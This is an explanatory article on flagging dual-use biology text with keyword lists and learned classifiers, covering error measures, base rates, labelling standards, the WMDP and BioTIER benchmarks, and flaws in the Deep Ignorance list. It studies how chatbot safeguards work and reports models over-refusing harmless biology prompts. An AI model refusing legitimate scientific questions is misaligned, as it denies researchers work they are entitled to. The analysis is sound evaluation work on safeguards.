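# Flagging dual-use biology text: keyword filters, learned classifiers and the cost of false positives

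## What is being flagged and how errors are counted

Dual-use biology text is writing that serves legitimate research or medicine but could also help someone cause biological harm. For example, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the same pathogen that the vaccine protects against, so a good protocol for making the vaccine is also useful for producing the pathogen. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives this example and also cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that came from research in which scientists isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

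AI developers and research institutions screen dual-use biology text with two kinds of software. A keyword filter flags a text when it contains listed terms or patterns; some papers call the list a blocklist. A learned classifier is a model trained on labelled examples, or instructed with a written definition, to score how likely a text is to be hazardous. Both miss some hazardous text and flag some harmless text, and much of the work in this field measures how often.

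### Agents, research and text

The most concrete public statement of what is dangerous in biology is the US government's list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession, use and transfer it regulates. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together, currently covers 63 of them, including the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, a bacterium that attacks plants, and the toxin ricin. The program had 230 laboratories and other entities registered to possess them in 2024, and it credits their research with better detection, prevention and treatment.

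A name from the list therefore shows that a text concerns something serious, but little about whether the text is dangerous. The name may not even determine whether the regulations apply. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* includes "avian influenza virus" but leaves out its low pathogenic strains, and it allows exclusions for weakened strains and inactive toxins.

Dual-use research of concern is a category of work, regardless of the organism studied. A US government advisory board defined it as life sciences research that "can be reasonably anticipated to provide knowledge, information products, or technologies" that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* (2017), which quotes the definition, also raises the difficulty that nobody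 can say how a piece of knowledge might be misapplied without some insight into the plans of those who would misapply it.

The phrase still appears throughout the literature on filters, but it no longer names current US policy. On July 20, 2026, the United States Government (2026) replaced the older rules with its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The new category is dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and reviving an extinct one. The policy describes this as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. The shift makes filters harder to write, because software can match a name on a list far more easily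 than it can recognise an outcome.

Both categories also describe agents and experiments, while a filter can only examine text. A newspaper article on the eradication of smallpox names a select agent but is of no use to an attacker. Someone still has to use the definitions to label individual texts.

### Where screening happens and what a flag leads to

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from very large collections of documents, and a developer can remove some of those documents before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for a set of mid-sized models in *Deep Ignorance*. They targeted proxy knowledge, which is biology that is not itself dangerous but is close enough to dangerous knowledge to stand in for it in experiments. Flagged documents are deleted. Using a keyword list alone removed 8.42% of the approximately 410 million documents in the main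 training phase, or roughly 34.5 million. Authors and readers get no notice of a deletion, so the only trace of a mistaken one is a gap in the finished model's knowledge.

Screening of a deployed model covers users' requests and the model's answers, and a flag has consequences for the user. On Anthropic's Fable models, classifiers run on every request. When one fires on a biology question, the system sends the question to Opus 5, a less capable model, and the user sees a notice and an answer labelled with that model's name. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. The checks also cover uploaded files, stored memory and web search results, so a flag can come from text the user never typed. Anthropic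 charges for requests that its biology classifiers stop before any answer appears, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. An earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, handled flags more crudely, by showing an error message. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* says this message means the filters found a matching pattern, and that the match may be a mistake.

OpenAI attaches heavier consequences to some flags. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a system that blocks the answer, starts an automated review, and brings in human reviewers where needed. Users can lose their accounts for misuse, and in egregious cases the company may notify the police. Flags can also apply to users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as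 potentially high risk.

Developers use keyword lists and classifiers both to clean training data and to monitor requests and answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, lists both methods for each use in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). It warns that monitoring filters may block legitimate scientific queries at a high rate.

People still do most of the flagging in documents such as grant proposals and abstracts. Under the 2026 policy, a scientist who applies for US federal money must state in writing whether the proposed work meets, or might meet, the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution write a risk-benefit analysis. A proposal still being considered for funding then needs a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk,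 which go to an independent review body that aims to make its recommendation within 90 days. The government will not fund work that meets the definition, but work that only might meet it can go ahead if the review finds that it does not. Reviewers may also audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year to check for false negatives.

Until that system exists, flagged projects have to wait. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main US funder of biomedical research, kept on hold every project already identified as potential dangerous gain-of-function research.

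Software plays a smaller but growing part in this setting. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (2026) used dictionaries of terms to sort 20,347 abstracts containing the phrase "gain of function", so that a person would have fewer to read. NIH has also run a term-matching tool over grants for a purpose unrelated to biological hazards. NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include 'Health Equity,' 'Structural Racism'* reports that NIH scanned grants for terms out of line with the administration's priorities and withheld new funding from those identified as misaligned until staff had assessed them.

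### One harmless sentence, two tools

Take a sentence that could come from an undergraduate laboratory report:

> We copied the human insulin gene with Taq DNA polymerase and joined it to a plasmid with T4 DNA ligase.

The enzyme Taq DNA polymerase copies DNA, and the enzyme T4 DNA ligase joins pieces of DNA. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry. Putting the insulin gene into bacteria is a standard way to make insulin.

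A keyword filter searches the sentence for strings on its list. Both enzymes appear in the sample of blocklist terms that O'Brien and colleagues printed, and their rule flags any document with two or more listed terms. If the sentence is treated as a whole document, it has two listed terms, so the filter flags it. The count would still be two if "insulin" were replaced with any other gene, harmless or not.

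A learned classifier reads the whole sentence. O'Brien and colleagues used ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small language model that they adapted to produce a score instead of text. It splits the sentence into word fragments, turns each into a list of numbers, and adjusts those numbers according to the surrounding fragments. A final layer reduces them to one score between 0 and 1, and the classifier flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. They trained it on 198,184 labelled documents, including tens of thousands of harmless biology papers. Many of those papers presumably mention the same enzymes, so the enzymes alone should carry little weight and the insulin sentence should score low, though this isn't guaranteed. The team set the threshold at 0.0105, so even a very low score can lead to a flag.

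Classifiers can also start from written rules. Anthropic drafts rules about which biology is allowed, produces training data from them, and trains the classifier on that data. The classifier's decision on the insulin sentence then depends on whether the rules allow routine cloning and on how wide a safety margin the company has chosen, because it deliberately blocks some content that is very likely benign.

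### Four outcomes and four measures

Any screened text ends up in one of four cells:

| | Hazardous text | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Not flagged** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged texts that are hazardous.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of hazardous texts that the filter flags.
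- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless texts that the filter flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both get worse when a filter flags harmless text. The false-positive rate is the fraction of all harmless text that gets flagged, while precision is the fraction of flags that are correct.

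F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is closer to the lower of the two. On a test set built from scientific papers, the keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues had a precision of 58.28% and a recall of 98.02%. The formula gives 2 × 0.5828 × 0.9802 / (0.5828 + 0.9802) = 0.731, which matches their published F1 of 73.10; a plain average would be 78.15. F1 leaves out true negatives and gives precision and recall equal weight. Equal weighting suits few screening jobs, because missing a hazard and blocking a student seldom do equal harm.

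All of these numbers depend on how the text is labeled. Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the scope of its rules, which cover professional virology. If the system diverts a vaccine researcher's question, the researcher would call that a mistake, but by Anthropic's definition the classifier worked correctly. Two developers can therefore report the same false-positive rate while blocking very different amounts of ordinary science.

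### Why rare hazards produce mostly false flags

The base rate is the share of all screened texts that are hazardous. Suppose a service screens 10 million requests, 100 of which are hazardous, using a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 95 | 99,999 | 100,094 |
| **Not flagged** | 5 | 9,899,901 | 9,899,906 |
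| **Total** | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 95 / 100,094, or about 0.1%. A reviewer who opened the flagged requests in random order would read about a thousand harmless ones for every hazardous one. Raising recall barely helps, because precision would still be about 0.1% if the classifier caught all 100 hazardous requests. For half the flags to be correct at the current recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in 105,000. Accuracy, the share of all texts that the filter gets right, is useless here because a filter that never flagged anything would score 99.999%, higher than the classifier's 99.0%.

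The general formula, with b for the base rate, is:

Precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

Developers often test on sets with similar numbers of hazardous and harmless texts, because a realistic sample would contain almost no hazardous texts on which to measure recall. On 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless texts, the same classifier produces 950 true flags and 10 false ones, for a precision of 99%. Only b has changed, while recall and the false-positive rate are the same as before.

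| Base rate | Precision at 95% recall and 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |

A rate of one in 100,000 may well be too high for a general chatbot. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that over about a year, hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons. That figure counts people, whereas the example counts requests, and it presumably includes only the people OpenAI noticed. But ChatGPT handles billions of requests.

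Precision fell similarly in real data. When O'Brien and colleagues added web pages to their test set of papers, the keyword list's precision dropped from 58.28% to 44.02%, while recall barely changed. The list had already flagged all the added pages, so every harmless page among them was necessarily a false positive. Across the whole project, a language model had labelled about 75,000 such pages, and it marked only about 11% as containing proxy knowledge. Of the three figures, 11% is the closest to the list's precision on the open web, though it relies on a model's labels rather than an expert's.

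The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless texts are counted. The published scores imply that the list flagged about 54% of the harmless texts in the test built from papers. It flagged 8.42% of the whole training collection, so its false-positive rate there cannot have been much above 8%. The test was harder because its harmless texts were mostly biology. OpenAI similarly warns that error rates from the deliberately difficult conversations it uses to test its models' own answers do not represent average traffic.

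An average over all traffic can mislead in the other direction. In the example above, suppose that one request in fifty, or 200,000 in total, is about biology, and that nearly all the false flags fall on these requests. The overall false-positive rate is still 1%, but a biologist using the service has about half of their harmless questions blocked.

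## Deciding what counts as hazardous and building a test set

All these error rates depend on how texts are labeled, and specialists have not agreed on one way to label them. People label a text by the organism it concerns, by the type of experiment it describes, or by how much it would help someone cause harm. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the AI policy institute GovAI, states that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models.

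### Organism, experiment or usefulness

Organism lists are the easiest to apply. A developer can copy the names on the select agent list or use biosafety levels, the four grades of laboratory containment. Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and level 4 is for pathogens such as Ebola virus. Biosafety levels cover far more organisms than the select agent list, but they exist to protect laboratory staff and the public from accidents, so a high level does not mean an organism would make a good weapon. NIH publishes a related scheme, which sorts organisms into risk groups, in an appendix to its genetic engineering guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing those guidelines and moving the groups into supporting materials, so anyone who bases a filter on the groups will have to watch for changes.

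US policy now defines hazardous research by the type of experiment. The July 2026 policy replaced the 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens, and the older documents of 2012, 2014 and 2017, but left the select agent regulations unchanged. The older rules on dual-use research covered certain experiments with specified agents and toxins, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The new policy covers any microorganism that can harm a person, animal, plant or other living thing. Funding agencies had until November 17, 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees, so there is little practice yet to show how reviewers will interpret the policy.

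The United States Government definition leaves a lot of room for judgement. Research has the potential for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would think it technically possible but highly unlikely. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a statement from the microbiologists' society ASM, which complained that the policy defines its categories broadly enough to impede work on outbreaks. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. It adds that about half of the 40 projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment.

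The third approach is to estimate uplift, the specialists' term for how much a text would help a reader who wanted to cause harm. The most direct way to measure uplift is an experiment on people. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that gave novices access to mid-2025 language models while they attempted laboratory tasks relevant to virology. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit, though there were signs of one on some individual steps. Nobody can run a trial for every document, so experts estimate uplift instead. Their estimates depend on who is reading, since a protocol that would help a beginner may contain nothing new to a virologist, and on what else is available. Reflection, a company that publishes its models for anyone to download, counts only the risk that a model adds to what comparable models already pose (*Beam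 Model Technical Report*, 2026). By that standard, a text becomes less hazardous once the same information is easy to find elsewhere.

Take a sentence of the kind that appears in many published abstracts:

> We grew tuberculosis bacteria with the antibiotic rifampicin and sequenced the survivors to find the mutations that made them resistant.

| Definition | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Organism: select agent list | Harmless | The bacterium is not on the list |
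| Organism: biosafety level 3 or above | Hazardous | Laboratories normally grow it at level 3 |
| Type of experiment | Needs review | Resistance to a useful drug is one of the policy's seven outcomes |
| Usefulness | Harmless | The sentence gives no procedure, and doctors use lists of such mutations to choose drugs |

Each definition suits a different job. A funder has reason to stop at this sentence because it describes work that someone might go on to do, but a chatbot would protect nobody by refusing to discuss it. For screening text, usefulness matches the concern most closely, but it is also the most expensive definition to label and the one experts are most likely to disagree on.

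### The WMDP papers

A test set needs many labelled texts, and a common source is *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Its core is a set of multiple-choice questions, 1,520 of them on biology, that test knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. The topics include bioterrorism, enhanced pandemic pathogens and dual-use virology, but 345 of the biology questions cover viral vectors, the modified viruses that doctors use in gene therapy.

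The biology questions come with two collections of scientific papers. The forget set contains 24,453 papers of proxy knowledge, and the retain set contains 66,360 papers on general biology. The names come from their original purpose, unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to lose some knowledge and keep the rest. The two sets also look like a ready-made test for a filter, because one holds hazardous papers and the other holds harmless ones.

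The compilers chose the harmless papers partly by excluding papers that contained keywords from the hazardous topics. That is sensible for unlearning, where a stray virology paper in the retain set would teach the model what it is supposed to forget. But it makes the set a poor test of a keyword filter, because it removes the harmless papers that the filter would wrongly flag.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 harmless biology papers mention a dangerous pathogen, and a keyword filter flags all 100 plus 10 of the others. Its false-positive rate is 110 / 1,000, or 11%. If someone removes the 100 papers before the test, the measured rate falls to 10 / 900, or 1.1%, even though the filter hasn't changed.

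The hazardous examples in a test set can also make a keyword filter look better than it is. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract their list of terms from the same 24,453 papers, so the list should find papers from that collection easily. This probably explains part of its 98% recall on their test of scientific papers. The list still flagged about 54% of the harmless texts, presumably because it includes everyday laboratory terms that the keyword exclusion did not cover. That rate could well be higher on an unselected sample of papers about infectious disease.

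The labels also apply to whole papers, and even a paper in the forget set contains harmless text, such as an ethics statement and a list of funders. A developer who splits the papers into passages the length of a chatbot request and gives each one its paper's label will label many harmless passages as hazardous.

### BioTIER

BioTIER, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is a more careful attempt to label by usefulness. It consists of 542 prompts in three risk sets:

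| Risk set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody among ordinary users or scientists |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | Verified researchers only |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and entered the benchmark only if the reviewers agreed. The team then checked which topics, organisms and styles were missing and wrote more prompts to fill the gaps. Requiring consensus produces clean labels, but it tends to exclude prompts that experts disagree on, and real users will send such prompts too. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the labels still involve subjective judgement about where risk begins.

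The benchmark can be used to test organism lists because the team tagged every prompt that involves a regulated agent. Only 82 of the 249 prompts in the most dangerous set have the tag, compared with 92 of the 149 in the middle set. A filter that looked only for regulated agents would therefore miss two-thirds of the requests that these experts, who label by usefulness, consider most dangerous. These proportions are weak evidence about real traffic, since they partly reflect which prompts the team chose to write. The middle set also includes requests for laboratory safety paperwork, because false paperwork could help someone buy controlled materials.

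Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from 10 developers on the prompts, ten times each, between April and July 2026. They counted a refusal whether it came from the model or from a separate filter. If no filter had blocked the answer, they used a vote among three other language models to decide whether it contained what the user had asked for. On the 398 prompts that a general user should not get answers to, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the 144 harmless prompts, most models answered more than 98%. Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3%.

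If a refusal counts as a flag, Sonnet 4.6 had a recall of 96.4% and a false-positive rate of 23.7%. The false-positive rate would be much lower on typical biology questions, because 60 of the 144 harmless prompts are deliberately close to the boundary, on subjects such as how vaccines work or the history of weapons programmes. The wrong refusals were concentrated among those 60 prompts. If all the wrong refusals were in that group, the model refused more than half of it.

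The false-positive rate depends heavily on which prompts count as harmless. For a service open only to verified scientists, the 149 prompts in the middle set would count as harmless, along with the 144 that everyone should get answers to. Sonnet 4.6 refused about 34 of those 144, a false-positive rate of about 24% if only they count as harmless. It also refused so many of the 398 restricted prompts that it must have refused at least 134 of the middle set, or about 90%. For the scientists' service, the same refusals would therefore include at least 168 of the 293 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of at least 57%.

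Developers also seem to draw the line in different places. Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. And the line moves, as four models that the team tested twice show:

| Model | Restricted prompts refused, first run | Refused on July 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
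| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Answers to the harmless prompts changed by about two percentage points or less. Gemini's improvement came with a new filter outside the model, which accounted for almost all of its refusals in July and none before. Scores for deployed models should therefore be reported with the date of the test.

In November 2026, Reflection used the benchmark in its report on Beam, its first downloadable model. Beam refused 64.6% of the restricted prompts, the second-highest rate among 13 open models. The best open model in the earlier study refused 47.1%, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because Reflection ran each prompt three times instead of ten and used a different trio of models as judges. The 64.6% also measures only recall, not false positives. On a separate in-house test covering many kinds of harm, Beam answered 81.5% of harmless requests, which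 suggests that its caution leads it to refuse some legitimate requests, but the test doesn't show how much this affects biologists.

### What a fair test set contains

The harmless texts should share vocabulary with the hazardous ones, because any filter will score well if it only has to separate virology protocols from cookery pages. BioTIER's 60 boundary prompts serve this purpose, and RefusalBench and BioSecBench-Refusal use matched or paired prompts. The harmless and hazardous texts should also be similar in style. BioTIER's harmless prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than its restricted ones, so a classifier that had only learned to flag long, practical questions would score better on it than it should.

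The test set needs separate categories for clinical notes and methods sections. A hospital note may mention botulinum toxin because a patient receives it for muscle spasms, or anthrax because a soldier has had the vaccine. A methods section describes how to grow, purify and measure material, so it reads like instructions even when the organism is baker's yeast. Testers should report the false-positive rate for each type of document, because the average can be low even when the rate is high for methods sections or biologists' questions.

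A test set should include both real and synthetic documents under each label, hazardous and harmless. Real hazardous documents are scarce and risky to share, so developers often have a language model write substitutes, as Anthropic did for some of its tests. Machine-written text is usually tidier than real text, which has typos, broken tables and long reference lists. If all the hazardous examples are synthetic and all the harmless ones are real, a classifier can score well by recognising machine writing.

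Rewritten copies of a document must go in the same set as the original, whether that is the training set or the test set. Researchers often enlarge a collection by having a model rewrite each document. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, used prompts for turning text into an article, a lecture and an exam, among others. Suppose a developer makes three copies of every document and then assigns 80% of all the texts to training at random. The chance that a given test document has no other version in the training data is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The other 99.2% of test documents have at least one version there, so the test partly measures memory. Developers can avoid this by splitting the originals first and then making the copies.

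The people who write the keyword list or set the threshold should not see the final test set, since they would adjust the filter to its examples. SecureBio withholds some BioTIER prompts to detect models that have trained on the rest. Developers and researchers must also apply for access, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*.

### How many texts are enough

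Suppose a filter wrongly flags 3 of 300 harmless texts. The observed false-positive rate is 1%, but a different sample of 300 might have produced one error or six. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result.

The textbook formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n the number of texts. Here it gives 1% ± 1.1%, and the lower end is below zero, which is impossible. The formula works poorly when there are only a few errors. The exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, looks for two true rates:

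- The lower limit is the rate at which 3 or more errors in 300 would occur only 2.5% of the time. This is about 0.2%.
- The upper limit is the rate at which 3 or fewer errors would occur only 2.5% of the time. This is about 2.9%.

For the upper limit, the equation to solve for p is:

Σ (k = 0 to 3) C(300, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025

C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 300 texts are the errors. The two limits correspond to about 20,000 and 290,000 false flags on a service with 10 million harmless requests. A company might be able to review 20,000 flags by hand, but hardly 290,000.

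Larger samples narrow the range slowly:

| Errors | Harmless texts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 3 | 300 | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Even if a model answers all 144 of BioTIER's harmless prompts, the confidence interval for its true refusal rate on such prompts extends up to 2.5%. For a single topic, with six prompts, it extends up to 46%.

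Repeated runs do not narrow these intervals much. Beam's three runs produced 1,194 answers to only 398 different restricted prompts, and a model that refuses a prompt once will usually refuse it again. If we count prompts instead of answers, the interval around Beam's 64.6% is roughly 60% to 69%. All these intervals are also calculated as if the texts were a random sample of what the filter will process, but prompts that experts wrote for a benchmark are not a random sample.

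Measuring a very low false-positive rate takes a very large sample. In the earlier example with 100 hazardous requests in 10 million, half the flags would be correct only if the false-positive rate fell to about one in 105,000. To show with 95% confidence that a filter had reached that rate, a tester would have to run it on about 315,000 harmless texts without a single false flag. No team of experts will write that many, but a developer can draw them from ordinary traffic. Nearly all of that traffic is harmless, so reviewers need to read only the texts that the filter flags.

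## Writing a keyword list and measuring it

A keyword filter takes the least compute of any tool to run on a test set, and most of its errors come from choices its author made while writing the list. The author has to collect terms, decide which spellings count as the same term, choose how many matches trigger a flag, and test the result.

### Collecting terms

The select agent list is an obvious place to start, but it contains only the names of organisms and toxins. Specialists can add methods and equipment by hand. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a list compiled by hand for text about dangerous AI, with entries such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". A developer can also add words that are much more common in hazardous texts than in harmless ones, or have a language model extract the technical terms.

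Choosing keywords from word counts still takes a lot of judgement. *Sensitivity and Precision of Search Strategies Built Using a Text‐Mining Word Frequency* compares librarians who searched for studies to include in medical reviews. For one review, two librarians used the same word-counting tool. One found 83.87% of the relevant records and the other 38.71%, while a conventional search found 58.06%. These percentages are consistent with a total of only 31 relevant records, so chance may explain some of the gap, but the results were inconsistent across the other reviews too.

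A list also needs synonyms. *Beyond blast* describes searches for one protein family using ten common keywords in nine search engines. The number of results varied widely by keyword. Formal names also change. O'Brien and colleagues' list includes "betaarterivirus suid 1", a species name for a pig virus that vets usually call PRRSV.

### Spelling and patterns

Before searching, the software should convert the text and the keyword list to the same form, with lower-case letters, one kind of hyphen, one way of writing Greek letters, and either British or American spelling. Otherwise it will treat "IFN-α" and "ifn-alpha" as different terms.

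Mistakes in the list itself are harder to notice. The 100 sample terms that O'Brien and colleagues printed include "haemophagocytic lymphohistocytosis", which lacks an "i", and "opaltm 7-color manual ihc kit", where a trademark symbol has become the letters "tm". An exact search will miss texts that spell these terms correctly unless the full list also has the correct forms. Neither term matters much for safety, but the same errors could occur in terms that do.

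The software should normally match whole words, because a search for the letters "ricin" will also flag every page that contains "pricing". But a strict whole-word search for "pathogen" misses "pathogens". Search patterns called regular expressions can specify which variations to accept.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, give a list of standard molecular biology terms that covers gene editing, synthesis, select agents and high-containment laboratories. Here is a shorter list on the same subjects:

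| Pattern | Catches | Does not catch |
|---|---|---|
| `\bgene[- ]edit` | gene editing, gene-edited | genome editing |
| `\bcrispr` | CRISPR, CRISPR-Cas9 | Cas9 on its own |
| `\bgene synthes` | gene synthesis, gene synthesiser | synthetic gene |
| `\bselect agents?\b` | select agent, select agents | the name of any particular agent |
| `\bbsl[- ]?[34]\b` | BSL-3, BSL 4, BSL3 | biosafety level 3 |

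The symbol `\b` marks the edge of a word, `[- ]` stands for a hyphen or a space, and a question mark makes the preceding item optional. All five patterns ignore capitals. They match much harmless writing, including most news coverage of gene therapy. Lee and colleagues did not use theirs as a filter. They argue that keywords cannot separate hazardous from benign knowledge, because the two share a vocabulary.

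Looser matching catches more variants but also more look-alikes. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) reports this trade-off for software that decides whether two company names belong to the same corporate family. On unrelated companies with similar names, exact matching gave a false match 1.0% of the time, while a method that compares three-letter fragments did so 4.6% of the time. Both rates were 0.0% on random pairs of names, so a test with only random pairs would not have shown the difference.

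### Choosing how many matches make a flag

The strictest rule flags a text on any match. A developer can instead require two or more matches, or a minimum density of matches per hundred or thousand words. The developer should also specify whether a repeated term counts once or every time.

Any rule that flags a text for reaching a fixed number of matches will flag long texts more often than short ones. Suppose listed terms appear at random in harmless biology writing, about once every 1,000 words. If m is the expected number of matches in a text, the chance of at least one match is 1 − e⁻ᵐ, and the chance of at least two is 1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + m).

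| Harmless text | Words | Flagged on any match | Flagged on two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to a chatbot | 30 | 3% | 0.04% |
| Abstract | 250 | 22% | 2.6% |
| Full paper | 5,000 | 99% | 96% |

Requiring two matches helps a lot with abstracts but hardly at all with full papers. Real terms cluster, so the actual numbers would differ, but keyword searches of the medical literature show a similar pattern. *A discovery system for narrative query graphs* reports that an ordinary keyword search had a precision of 64% to 76% on abstracts but only 20% to 24% on full texts. The questions used for abstracts and full texts were different, so length may not fully explain the gap.

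Short texts, by contrast, are easier for a keyword filter to miss. *Semi-automated curation of protein subcellular localization* describes a search that combined protein names with three categories of keywords. It found 79.1% of the relevant papers but only 30.3% of the relevant sentences, since a sentence has much less room for the right words to appear. A rule that requires two keyword matches and was tuned on papers could likewise miss many hazardous 30-word questions.

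A density rule corrects for length, but one hazardous page in a 300-page thesis would barely raise the overall density. Measuring density in overlapping windows of a few hundred words avoids this, though a long document then has more chances to trigger a false flag.

### Setting a target before the test

It helps to set limits in advance on both missed documents and lost data. *Alignment Pretraining* aimed to catch all 230 relevant documents in a labelled set of 529 while removing less than 10% of the training data. A fair estimate of recall still requires new documents, because whoever wrote the list may have added terms just to catch those 230.

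Recall is also worth measuring for each agent, because average recall can be high even when the list lacks an organism's common abbreviation. Marshall and colleagues record the standardised name, type and taxonomic family of the agent for each BioTIER prompt that mentions one, which makes this possible. BioTIER has 542 prompts, so many agents will have too few for a reliable rate, but even one miss may point to a missing synonym.

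### The Deep Ignorance list

The fullest published account of a biology keyword list is the one by O'Brien and colleagues. They built it in three steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, read 15,231 papers of proxy knowledge and extracted technical terms, such as organisms, compounds, methods and acronyms. The instructions ruled out common English words, general scientific words and terms that COVID-19 had made familiar, including "coronavirus".
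2. The same model then looked at each term on its own and judged whether it was relevant to biological risk. The team redacted the criteria.
3. The team removed terms that were too common in general biology papers. They chose the cut-off by trying different values on validation data, which they kept separate from the final test.

This left 6,178 terms. The model did not fully follow its instructions, since the printed sample includes "coronaviruses". Many of the sampled terms are harmless.

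According to the paper's main text, the terms came from all 24,453 papers in the hazardous collection, but according to the appendix, the number was 15,231, which is the number assigned to training. The difference matters because the full collection includes the papers in the final test. The appendix is more detailed, so its figure is probably correct.

The team set the frequency cut-off at 0.4 but described it in two ways that do not match. In one description, the cut-off applies to the percentage of hazardous papers that contain the term divided by the number of general biology papers that contain it. Dividing a percentage by a count makes little sense, so the team may have meant a percentage in both places. In the other description, hazardous papers account for at least 40% of a term's occurrences.

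A term might appear in 40 of the 15,231 hazardous papers (0.26%) and 200 of the 59,041 harmless ones (0.34%). Under the first description, the ratio of these percentages is about 0.78, so the term stays on the list. Under the second, it comes off because only 40 of the 240 papers that contain it, or 17%, are hazardous. The second description is more plausible, because the first would keep terms that are more than twice as common in harmless papers as in hazardous ones. Anyone rebuilding the list should check the filtering code, which the team has released.

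The paper is also inconsistent about the rule for flagging a document. It says that a document needs two or more listed terms, but also that documents pass if they "do not contain more than two". Both statements remain in the 2026 conference version, which also has a diagram where the single word "pathogens" sends a sentence about covering your cough to the next stage. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues give the rule as two or more, which is probably what they used. The insulin sentence from the undergraduate report has exactly two listed terms, so it would be flagged under the first rule but pass under the second.

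### Precision, recall and false positives

O'Brien and colleagues tested the list on two sets of documents. The first contains labelled papers and a language model's rewrites of them. The second adds web pages that a language model labelled.

| | Papers and rewrites | With web pages added |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 9,782 | 10,809 |
| Harmless documents | 12,884 | 19,521 |
| Precision | 58.28% | 44.02% |
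| Recall | 98.02% | 98.21% |

They did not publish false-positive rates, but these figures are enough to calculate them. In the first test, the list flagged 98.02% of 9,782 hazardous documents, or about 9,588. Those made up 58.28% of all flags, so there were about 16,452 flags, of which about 6,864 were on harmless documents. The test had 12,884 harmless documents, so the false-positive rate was about 53%. Working from the published accuracy instead gives 53.5%. The same calculation for the second test gives about 13,500 false flags among 19,521 harmless documents, or 69%.

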